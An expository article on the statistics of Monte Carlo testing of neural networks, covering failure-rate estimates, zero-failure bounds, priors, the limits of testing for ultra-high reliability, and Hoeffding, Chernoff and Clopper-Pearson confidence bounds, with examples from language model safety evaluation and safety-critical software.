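# Monte Carlo estimates of how often a neural network fails: error bounds, sample sizes and the assumptions behind them

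## What is estimated, and what a confidence statement means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Image classifiers, aircraft controllers and language models are often neural networks, and inspecting their weights does not reveal how often they will fail. In Monte Carlo testing, a tester runs the network on randomly drawn inputs and counts how many results break a stated rule. The tester then uses statistics to work out how far the observed failure rate may be from the true rate.

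One trial consists of drawing an input, running the network on it and labelling the result. A trial is a violation if the network's behaviour breaks the rule, and the violation probability, p, is the chance that a random trial is a violation. If 3 trials in 1,000 are violations, 0.3% is an estimate of p. Another 1,000 trials might well give 1 violation or 6, and the statistics deal with this variation between samples.

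### What p depends on

Before p has a value at all, the tester must settle four things: the system, the input distribution, the rule and the judge.

For a classifier or a controller, the system is little more than the network and its weights. For a language model, it also includes the prompt template (the standing text around the user's words) and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent each prompt in a safety set to one model 100 times at each temperature. The share of failures was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0, an increase of more than a third from lowest to highest, so a report that omits the temperature leaves out something that affects the result. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES,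 an international network of public AI measurement bodies, also asks evaluators to record the model version, the state of any safeguards and the company that serves the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when run by different providers.

A network's failure rate is defined only for a given input distribution, the probability law from which the tester draws inputs. Suppose a driving controller breaks its rule on 1% of wet-road inputs and 0.1% of dry-road inputs. If one input in ten is wet-road, p is 0.19%; if half are, p is 0.55%.

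The rule defines a violation, and the judge applies that definition to each result. Sometimes one formula does both. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write the rule as a function s of the input x, with a violation wherever s(x) ≥ 0. For a network that steers an unmanned aircraft, such a function can encode the events that lead to a collision. No formula will decide whether a chatbot's answer helps a poisoner, so a person or a second model has to read it, and p becomes the chance that this judge labels the answer a violation, correctly or not. The details of the rule also affect p. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, test language models on school mathematics by taking a majority vote over K answers and counting ties as failures, so a different K would give a different p.

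### Two sources of chance in a language model

A classifier with fixed weights returns the same label for the same image, so the only randomness in a trial comes from which image is drawn. A language model adds a second source because it samples its answer. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the randomness from sampling. NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary, for example with how a provider batches requests.

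Write q(x) for the per-prompt violation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to the fixed prompt x is a violation. Then p is the average of q(x) over the input distribution:

p = E[q(x)].

Very different models can share the same average. Let model A have q = 1% on every prompt, and let model B have q = 100% on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. Both have p = 1%, and a test that takes one answer per prompt cannot tell them apart. A user who sends the same prompt 100 times can. With model A this user meets at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%, whatever the prompt. With model B, 99 users in 100 never see a violation and the last sees nothing else. The variance of a single trial splits accordingly into a part between prompts and a part within them:

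p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)].

For model A the first term is zero; for model B the second is.

Broadwater's 5.5% at temperature 0 is an average over prompts, so by itself it cannot show whether many prompts fail occasionally or a few always fail. Other evidence suggests that real models behave a good deal like B. On one template of school problems, Kim and colleagues traced about 82% of the failures of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to a single value, the fraction 2/7. But their majority vote filters out scattered errors, so the failures look more concentrated than they would with single answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) covers easy tasks in families of four similar prompts, with six runs per prompt. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt. Rare failures scattered at random would also mostly hit one prompt per family,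 so this is weaker evidence of concentration than it looks. The comparison across models is stronger evidence. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, against 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt.

A tester has to choose which quantity to report. Running 200 fixed prompts a thousand times each gives a very precise average of q over those prompts, but may still give a poor estimate of p for the population they came from. NIST, the US standards agency, makes this distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, and warns that two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. Sometimes the quantity of interest is the largest per-prompt probabilities rather than the average. Jones, Tong and colleagues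 (2025) study these in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, because a model that looks safe in a small trial may still receive its worst prompts among billions of requests.

### The estimate and its error

Let Xᵢ be 1 if trial i is a violation and 0 if not. The number of violations in n trials is k = X₁ + … + Xₙ, and the Monte Carlo estimate of p is the observed share, k/n.

Each Xᵢ has mean p, so k/n has mean p too: the estimate is right on average, for any n. For the spread, note that Xᵢ² = Xᵢ, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. Hence Var(Xᵢ) = E[Xᵢ²] − p² = p − p² = p(1 − p). If the trials are independent their variances add, k has variance np(1 − p), and dividing k by n divides the variance by n²:

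Var(k/n) = p(1 − p)/n.

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and p. It shrinks as p shrinks, which sounds like good news for anyone testing a reliable network. But p shrinks faster. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error,

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np),

and np is the expected number of violations. For small p, then, precision depends on how many violations the tester expects to see, and a huge n does not help if np stays small. With 10,000 trials:

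| p | Expected violations | Standard error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0003 | 32% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.00003 | 316% |

At p = 0.0001, an estimate from 10,000 runs is close to useless. About 37% of such tests have no violations and give an estimate of zero, another 37% have exactly one and give the correct value, and the rest overestimate p by a factor of two or more. Kim and colleagues calculate that plain sampling needs about ten million runs of the model to bring the relative error down to 10% at p = 0.00001.

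### Confidence and credibility

The standard error depends on p, which the tester does not know. The usual remedy is to substitute k/n for p, but this does not work for reliable networks. When k = 0, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the test had proved that the network never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give this as one of their objections to error bars based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many trials follow a bell curve.

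An upper confidence bound avoids the problem. It is a recipe that turns the count k into a number U(k), chosen so that at the 95% level

P(U(k) ≥ p) ≥ 0.95, whatever the value of p.

The probability here refers to repeated tests. The violation probability p is fixed, while U(k) varies with k from test to test. Once the test is over, U(k) is a particular number, such as 0.003, and p either lies below it or does not. Jerzy Neyman, who laid the foundations of the theory of confidence intervals in 1937, asked whether the true value then has a 95% probability of lying within the computed limits. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, quote his reply: "The answer is obviously in the negative."

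In practice nobody runs the repeated tests, but they can be simulated. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 datasets from each at several sizes, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions per dataset, the bell-curve interval labelled 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time, a shortfall that nobody could have detected from a single dataset.

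The method's success rate need not apply to a particular interval, as an example that Morey and colleagues take from the statistical literature shows. A lost submersible, 10 metres long with its hatch at the midpoint, releases two bubbles from random points along its length. The interval between the bubbles contains the hatch whenever they come from opposite halves. This happens half the time, so the interval is a valid 50% confidence interval. If the bubbles surface nine metres apart, they must have come from opposite halves, so the interval certainly contains the hatch. If they surface half a metre apart, the interval contains the hatch only about 5% of the time.

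A Bayesian credible bound does give a probability for the particular test that was run. The tester starts with a prior distribution, which states how probable each value of p was before the test, and updates it on the trial results using Bayes' theorem. The bound is the value below which p then lies with 95% probability. This probability is justified only if the prior is believable.

Confidence bounds and credible bounds are easiest to confuse after a test with no violations, because the two can be almost equal. Suppose 1,000 trials produce no violations. The 95% confidence bound is the value u of p at which this result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 and u = 0.002991. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally probable, the credible bound comes from the same equation with 1,001 in place of 1,000, and is 0.002988. Both round to 0.3%, but only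 the credible bound supports the statement that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, and that probability depends on the prior.

This reading fails when good networks are rare. Suppose that a supplier has 10,000 networks, of which 100 are good, with p = 0.0001, and 9,900 are bad, with p = 0.004. A tester runs 1,000 trials on each. About 90 of the good networks show no violations, and neither do about 180 of the bad ones, since 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ is 1.8%. All 270 receive an upper bound of 0.003 at 95% confidence, and that bound is false for two thirds of them. The 95% guarantee still holds, because every network with a violation gets a bound above 0.004, so only 180 of the 10,000 bounds are wrong, fewer than 2%. If nine in ten networks had been good, the bound would have been false for only about two in a thousand of the networks with no violations. The confidence bound is the same in both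 cases because it doesn't take into account how common good networks are.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how many miles a self-driving car must cover without a fatality to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles in the US data for 2013. At 95% confidence the classical answer is 275 million miles, and a uniform prior changes it by one mile. They then replace the uniform prior with a limited belief, that the car is 90% likely to be a hundred times safer than a human driver, and take the least favourable prior that fits it. That prior starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim, and 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to raise them to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. If the initial belief is only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and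 the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

A uniform prior puts 99% of the initial probability on p above 1%, which hardly anyone believes of a network whose violations are expected to be rare, so it is not a neutral default. A confidence bound needs no prior, but it guarantees only how often the method gives a correct bound. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that even this 95% rate holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct.

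### Formal verification and adversarial search

Two older ways of checking a network do not involve probability. Formal verification tries to determine by proof whether any input in an allowed set breaks the rule. Adversarial search looks for such an input, typically by changing a starting input step by step to bring the network closer to a violation. A successful search shows that a violating input exists, but a failed one may mean either that there is none or that the search was poor. The search does not estimate p in either case.

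In 2018, Webb and colleagues proposed recasting verification as estimating a probability. They objected that a yes-or-no answer does not show how common violating inputs are once one has been found, and that where none exists, the proof could require more computation than was feasible for networks of the size then in use. For most applications, they argued, it is enough to show that p lies below an acceptable level of risk. Mangal, Nori and Orso reached a similar view at about the same time in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*. They wrote that a network that fails only on very unlikely inputs may reasonably count as robust, and that neither a proof over all inputs nor a single counterexample measures that. They also appealed to the randomness of training, which is a weaker argument. Random training may make a flawless network improbable,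 but the weights are fixed once training ends, and p depends on the inputs the network then receives.

An experiment by Webb and colleagues shows that a network can violate a rule even when billions of random samples reveal no violation. They tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide against 500 rules. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of the rules could be violated and 328 could not. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per rule found no violations of the 328, but it also missed violations of 8 of the 172 that a splitting method designed for rare events found. For each of those 8 rules, a violating input exists, but with no violations in ten billion samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a violation is about 3 in 10 billion under the uniform distribution they sampled from.

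Whether that is reassuring depends on who chooses the inputs. Webb and colleagues concede that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest violating input may matter more than how common such inputs are, and that violating inputs can exist even when their total probability is exactly zero. Most research on robustness still focuses on the worst case, according to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025).

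## What a test with no failures shows

If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no violations, the estimate k/n is zero. That estimate gives little information by itself, but the test still limits how large p can plausibly be, because a network that fails often would probably have failed at least once.

### The zero-failure bound

A trial is clean if it is not a violation, and a test is clean if all its trials are. If the violation probability were p₀, one trial would be clean with probability 1 − p₀, and a test of n independent trials would be clean with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For p₀ = 0.01 and n = 100, this is about 37%, so a hundred clean trials are weak evidence against a violation probability of 1%. With 299 trials, the chance of a clean test falls just below 5%.

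The upper confidence bound is the value of p₀ at which a clean test would have probability exactly δ:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ = δ.

Taking the nth root gives the bound that a clean test of length n supports:

p₀ = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Taking logarithms instead gives the number of clean trials that a chosen bound requires, rounded up:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p₀).

After a test with no failures, the bound is wrong only if the true failure probability p is above p₀. A network with p above p₀ has a probability of less than δ of completing the test without a failure.

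For small p₀, ln(1 − p₀) is approximately −p₀, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. The bound at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n. The rule comes from medicine, where small trials often end without any cases of a feared complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal 1983 discussion of why seeing no such events does not show that there is no risk.

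| Bound on p | Clean trials at 95% | Clean trials at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Higher confidence is cheap. Going from 95% to 99% takes 54% more trials, and even an error probability of one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many as 95%, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. A smaller bound is expensive, since each extra zero in p₀ multiplies n by ten. (The same formula gives the sample sizes for Wilks tolerance limits, which concern the worst value in a sample.)

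Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra instances, which helps a tester who needs several bounds to hold at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists seven kinds of critical error for software that reads financial documents, including a wrong amount, a wrong currency and a figure assigned to the wrong period. A tester can keep the chance of any false bound below 5% by dividing δ by seven. A bound of 0.001 on each kind of error then takes 4,940 instances without that error, compared with 2,995 for a single bound.

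Safety tests of language models are mostly much shorter than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the formula to eight published test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If the prompts count as independent draws, seven of the eight suites are large enough for a run with no failures to support a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, but none could support 0.1%. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, gives a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. Developers could publish such bounds without running more tests, but in nine public safety disclosures Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful answers and trials. A reader cannot calculate a bound from "no harmful outputs" without the number of trials.

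### What a clean test leaves open

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on p but no positive lower bound. A network that never fails is certain to pass, and one with p = 0.000000001 is almost certain to, so passing does not distinguish them.

When failures are rare, a clean test also does little to distinguish a tolerable network from one twice as bad. Kaur compares failure rates of p = 0.001 and p = 0.0005. The worse network passes 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time and the better one 77%, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the network is the worse one by only 0.77. At ten times those rates, the chances of a clean run are 0.5% and 7.4%, and a clean result cuts the odds almost fourteenfold. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare ones. The broad conclusion holds, but the exact sample sizes depend on the choice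 of two rates so close together. Cutting the odds on p = 0.001 by a factor of ten takes about 4,600 clean trials if the alternative is p = 0.0005, and about 2,300 if the alternative is a network that never fails.

A network can pass a test with no failures and still fail many times in heavy use. A network with p = 0.0001 has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If people then use it a million times a day on similar inputs, it will produce about 100 violations a day. This rate is within the rule of three's upper bound for 3,000 clean trials, which is p = 0.001, or 1,000 violations a day.

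A developer who knows that the test allows no failures may tune the system to pass it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes this possibility into account. For example, a tumour detector that flags every scan never misses a tumour, so the bound on its miss rate is valid, but the detector is useless. Either the pass rule or a second test has to count false alarms as well.

### How far the prior decides the answer

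Credible and confidence bounds nearly agree after a test with no failures (k = 0) because the prior is uniform. Other priors that seem just as neutral give quite different credible bounds.

The beta distributions are a convenient family of priors, with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). Each clean trial multiplies the density by 1 − p, so after n clean trials the posterior is also a beta distribution, with b + n in place of b and a unchanged. The value of a controls how much weight the prior puts near zero, where a clean test provides little information. The uniform prior has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians like because it gives the same answer whatever scale they use to express p, has a = b = ½. The third prior in this table, with a = 0.1 and b = 1, suits someone who expects networks to be either quite bad or extremely good.

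| Prior | Probability that p < 0.001 before the test | 95% bound after n clean trials | Clean trials for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 3.0/n | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 1.9/n | about 1,920 |
| a = 0.1, b = 1 | 50% | 0.58/n | about 580 |

Because the test found no violations (k = 0), the choice of prior changes the bound by up to a factor of five. If there had been 100 violations in 100,000 trials, the prior would have mattered little, and the three posterior means would all have been between 0.00100 and 0.00101.

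A prior meant to express no opinion can give an unusable posterior when a test records no failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, try such a prior for a program's failure rate, shrinking its parameters towards zero so that it influences the result as little as possible. This works if the test recorded some failures, but if it recorded none, the posterior density grows so fast near zero that the area under it is infinite, and it no longer defines any probabilities.

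Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much the required number of trials can depend on unexamined details of the prior. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials justify about 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean too. They then keep only the probabilities which that prior assigns to three ranges of p: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and above one in ten thousand. Within each range, they let the prior take whatever shape is least favourable to the claim. The requirement rises to 46,861 clean trials, and for the other claims and cut-off points they tried, it lies between about 39,000 and 52,000. The uniform prior's smooth shape had therefore reduced the required testing by roughly nine tenths, although few people would defend that shape as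 their considered belief.

### Why testing alone cannot establish extremely low rates

Engineers faced this problem in software long before they faced it in neural networks. The most quoted requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not absurd. They asked whether anyone could know that a program had met it.

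They take the best news that testing can bring, a period t₀ without failure. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, with a flat prior on λ. The posterior density of λ is then t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over it gives

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours, the network would need 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, of testing without failure. The result for separate trials is almost the same. With a uniform prior on p, the probability of m more trials without failure after n such trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so a network that has passed 3,000 trials is about as likely as not to fail at least once in the next 3,000.

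A more optimistic prior shortens the test, but only by assuming most of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the prior already puts that chance at 45.8%, so the test adds only 4.2 percentage points.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion by classical methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side reduces the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

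Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. In the first, testers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, it predicted that 23 faults would have to be repaired to reach the target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. In the second, separate teams write three versions of the program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Showing directly that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing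 as the original claim.

This argument depends on how long testing takes, and Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. Small neural networks partly fit that description, since a computer can run them far faster than real time. Webb and colleagues ran ten billion inputs for each rule, but even ten billion inputs without a failure only bound p at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per input. A flight controller that takes ten inputs a second receives 36,000 an hour, so the bound on its hourly failure rate is about 10⁻⁵, which is about ten thousand times too high. The test inputs also came from a uniform distribution that a computer could sample at will, unlike the weather an aircraft encounters.

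The argument has held up. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends probabilistic testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. The argument does not rule out modest targets, since ordinary testing can establish a bound of 0.001 or 0.0001 on the failure probability per trial. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, so plant designers had to get the rest of their safety from other sources.

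### Combining a clean test with other evidence

Nobody has found a flaw in the arithmetic, but the main reply is that an assessor seldom has only the test to go on. There may also be proofs about parts of the design, a record of similar systems, or a simple backup device. Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain from such evidence, partly because it is usually limited too. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all ten attempts so far, an assessor who started with no knowledge of its success rate would give the eleventh attempt an 11/12 probability of success, which is far below the confidence an aircraft needs.

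Conservative Bayesian inference is a later attempt to weigh such evidence properly. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses whichever prior consistent with them is least favourable to the claim. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), the assessor states a single belief, for instance 99% confidence that p is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts 99% of the probability at p = 0.0005 and the other 1% at p = 1, a system that always fails. The expected failure probability is then 0.0105, of which 0.01 comes from the 1% of doubt.

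One clean trial rules out p = 1, and further clean trials push the doubtful 1% towards smaller values of p. After 50 clean trials, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.00057. With a uniform prior, the same trials would give an expected failure probability of 1/52, or about 0.019. The test is valuable because it rules out a disastrous system, which the stated belief could not do, but 50 trials could not have produced a figure as low as 0.00057 without that belief.

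More trials will not take the figure below 0.0005 either. The assessor did not specify how probability is spread below that value, so the worst-case prior puts none there. Zhao and colleagues find the same limit for self-driving cars. If the assessor starts with some confidence that the cars meet a safety goal, no number of fatality-free miles supports a bound tighter than that goal.

An assessor can get past the limit by giving some probability to the system having no faults. Suppose that, within the same 99%, the assessor gives a 90% probability to p being exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials without a failure then reduce the worst-case expected failure probability to 0.00003. If the assessor gives only a 10% probability to p being zero, the figure is 0.0004. Such a belief may be reasonable for a small program with simple functions and a formal proof. It is very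 hard to defend for a neural network, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects it for self-driving cars because their software relies on imperfect machine learning.

The strong prior belief that let Zhao and colleagues cut the required mileage therefore needs support from something other than the network. They suggest basing it on safety monitors that don't use machine learning, such as a simple device that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. This design is sensible, but the belief is then about the whole car rather than the network. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of stopping the car, and a filter that screens its answers is usually another neural network whose failure rate is also unknown.

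Even when the prior belief is well founded, the result depends on other assumptions. Bishop and colleagues assume that the judge never misses a failure and that test cases occur as often in testing as they would in operation. The standard calculation also treats trials as independent, and Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the conservative results significantly. Finally, the prior that gives the most conservative result for one claim, such as a bound on p, may give a less conservative result for another, such as surviving the next 1,000 trials. Zhao and colleagues warn that anyone who reuses that prior for the second claim will be too optimistic.

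The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, shows how a test with no failures can help when the target is modest. According to Bishop and colleagues, the reactor's shutdown software was originally required to have at most 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted that figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing was done only after the licence was granted, and it supported 10⁻³ with high confidence. Showing a failure rate of at most 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes 4,603 trials without a failure and does not require a prior.

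## Confidence bounds when some failures are seen

The zero-failure bound does not apply once a test finds a violation. Several other formulas are in use, and they can give very different bounds. Suppose a tester sees 3 violations in 1,000 independent trials and wants a 95% upper confidence bound on p. The formula in most textbooks gives 0.0058. The simplest formula that comes with a proof gives 0.042, about seven times as large.

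### Hoeffding's inequality

An upper bound on p is too low when a test happens to show too few violations, so its reliability depends on the chance that the observed share k/n falls below p by ε or more. In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding published a limit on this chance that holds for every p and every n.

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity Y that is never negative satisfies P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a. (If Y averages 1, it can reach 20 at most one time in twenty.) Take Y to be e^(−tk), where t is any positive number. This is large exactly when k is small, so

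P(k ≤ n(p − ε)) = P(e^(−tk) ≥ e^(−tn(p−ε))) ≤ e^(tn(p−ε)) E[e^(−tk)].

Independence now simplifies the average on the right. Since k is the sum X₁ + … + Xₙ, e^(−tk) is a product with one factor for each trial, and for independent trials the average of a product is the product of the averages. A trial's factor is e^(−t) with probability p and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 − p + pe^(−t). Hence

P(k/n ≤ p − ε) ≤ [e^(t(p−ε)) (1 − p + pe^(−t))]ⁿ.

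This holds for every positive t, and it remains to choose a good one. Let L(t) = ln(1 − p + pe^(−t)). At t = 0, L is zero and its slope is −p. Its second derivative is w(1 − w), where w = pe^(−t)/(1 − p + pe^(−t)). Because w lies between 0 and 1, w(1 − w) is never more than 1/4, and Taylor's theorem gives L(t) ≤ −pt + t²/8. The terms in p cancel, which leaves a limit of e^(n(t²/8 − tε)). This is smallest at t = 4ε:

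P(k/n ≤ p − ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the margin, ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 trials and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.0387, so the upper bound after 3 violations is 0.0417.

Hoeffding's margin does not depend on k. After 1,000 trials with no failures, Hoeffding's bound is still 0.0387, while the zero-failure formula gives 0.0030. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it replaces w(1 − w) with 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss. A trial with p near 0.008 has a variance about thirty times smaller.

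### The Chernoff bound

The bound named after Herman Chernoff follows from the same steps without that replacement. Write f for p − ε and choose the t that makes the exact expression as small as possible. The slope is zero when w = f, which means e^(−t) = f(1 − p)/(p(1 − f)). Substituting this value gives

P(k/n ≤ f) ≤ e^(−nD(f‖p)), where D(f‖p) = f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)).

D is the relative entropy, which is zero when f = p and grows as an observed share of f becomes harder to explain by a violation probability of p. The upper confidence bound is the value of p above k/n at which nD(k/n‖p) = ln(1/δ). It has no simple formula but can be computed quickly. For 3 violations in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.0094, less than a quarter of Hoeffding's figure.

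When k = 0, D(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), and the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. This is the zero-failure formula, so the Chernoff bound is exact when a test finds no failures. When there are failures, the bound is somewhat too large because Markov's inequality gives too high a probability for a low count.

Both bounds also hold for scores anywhere between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating of how harmful an answer is. On that range the curve e^(−tx) lies below the straight line joining its ends, so the average of e^(−tx) for a score x with mean p is at most 1 − p + pe^(−t). The trials must be independent, but they can have different means, in which case p is the average of those means.

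### Okamoto's and Bernstein's bounds

Masashi Okamoto proved the limit e^(−2nε²) for yes-or-no trials in 1958, before Hoeffding extended it to other bounded quantities, and some work on statistical checking of software therefore uses Okamoto's name for it. Okamoto also gave a sharper version for p up to one half:

P(k/n ≤ p − ε) ≤ e^(−nε²/(2p(1−p))).

This follows from the Chernoff bound. The second derivative of D(f‖p) with respect to f is 1/(f(1 − f)), which is at least 1/(p(1 − p)) when f < p ≤ 1/2, so D(p − ε‖p) is at least ε²/(2p(1 − p)). This replaces Hoeffding's 1/4 with the true variance p(1 − p) and lowers the upper bound in the example to 0.0111.

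Bernstein's inequality has a similar form, with the variance σ² of a single trial and a small correction:

P(k/n ≤ p − ε) ≤ e^(−nε²/(2σ² + 2ε/3)).

With σ² = p(1 − p), Bernstein's bound gives 0.0127 in the example, slightly worse than Okamoto's bound. It is more useful for fractional scores. If a judge rates nearly every answer close to 0.3, σ² is far below 0.3 × 0.7, and Bernstein's bound can be tighter than the Chernoff bound, which does not account for the low variance. Testers seldom know σ², so "empirical" versions use the sample variance instead and add a larger correction. One standard version gives 0.016 in the example.

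The choice among these inequalities can greatly change how many runs a test needs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that decides whether the share of inputs with some property is below a threshold. The paper compares the tool with a baseline that applies a Chernoff-type bound directly. With a margin of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the baseline needs over 55 million runs, which take more than 1,083 GPU hours for a large image classifier. Hoeffding's inequality justifies the same decision with 9.2 million runs, so five sixths of the baseline's runs are due to a loose constant.

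The bound that Baluta and colleagues give for overestimates, e^(−nε²/(3p)), is also false when ε is larger than p. If p = 0.001, a single trial has a one in a thousand chance of being a violation, which would make the observed share 1. For ε = 0.5, the formula puts the chance of overestimating p by 0.5 or more below e^(−83). The baseline's sample size is still sufficient, because Hoeffding's inequality justifies it.

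### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson avoided inequalities altogether in 1934 by working with the binomial distribution itself. Let K be the number of violations in a repeated test of n trials. The interval for an observed count k runs from L to U, where

P(K ≥ k) = δ/2 if p = L, and P(K ≤ k) = δ/2 if p = U.

Written out, the second equation is

Σ C(n, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/2, summed over j from 0 to k,

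where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. L is 0 when k = 0, and U is 1 when k = n. A tester who wants only an upper bound puts the whole of δ into the equation for U. For 3 violations in 1,000 trials that gives 0.0077, and the two-sided interval runs from 0.0006 to 0.0087.

Software computes U as a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. A uniform prior gives a beta posterior with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, so the credible bound is almost the same as U (0.00773 compared with 0.00774).

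To prove the coverage guarantee, let p be the true violation probability. The chance of seeing k or fewer violations shrinks as the violation probability grows, and it is exactly δ when the violation probability is U(k). So if U(k) is below p, the chance of seeing k or fewer violations at p is less than δ. This holds for the highest count whose upper bound is below p. The upper bound is wrong only when the test produces that count or a lower one, which happens with probability less than δ. The same argument works for the lower bound, so using δ/2 on each side keeps the total chance of error at most δ.

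The method is conservative because counts are whole numbers. Suppose p = 0.005 and n = 1,000. The chance of at most 1 violation is 4.0%, and the chance of at most 2 is 12.4%. No cut-off gives exactly 5%, so the one-sided bound falls below p in 4.0% of tests, which means its coverage is 96.0%. If p is 0.0025, the coverage is 100%, because even a test with no violations gives a bound of 0.0030.

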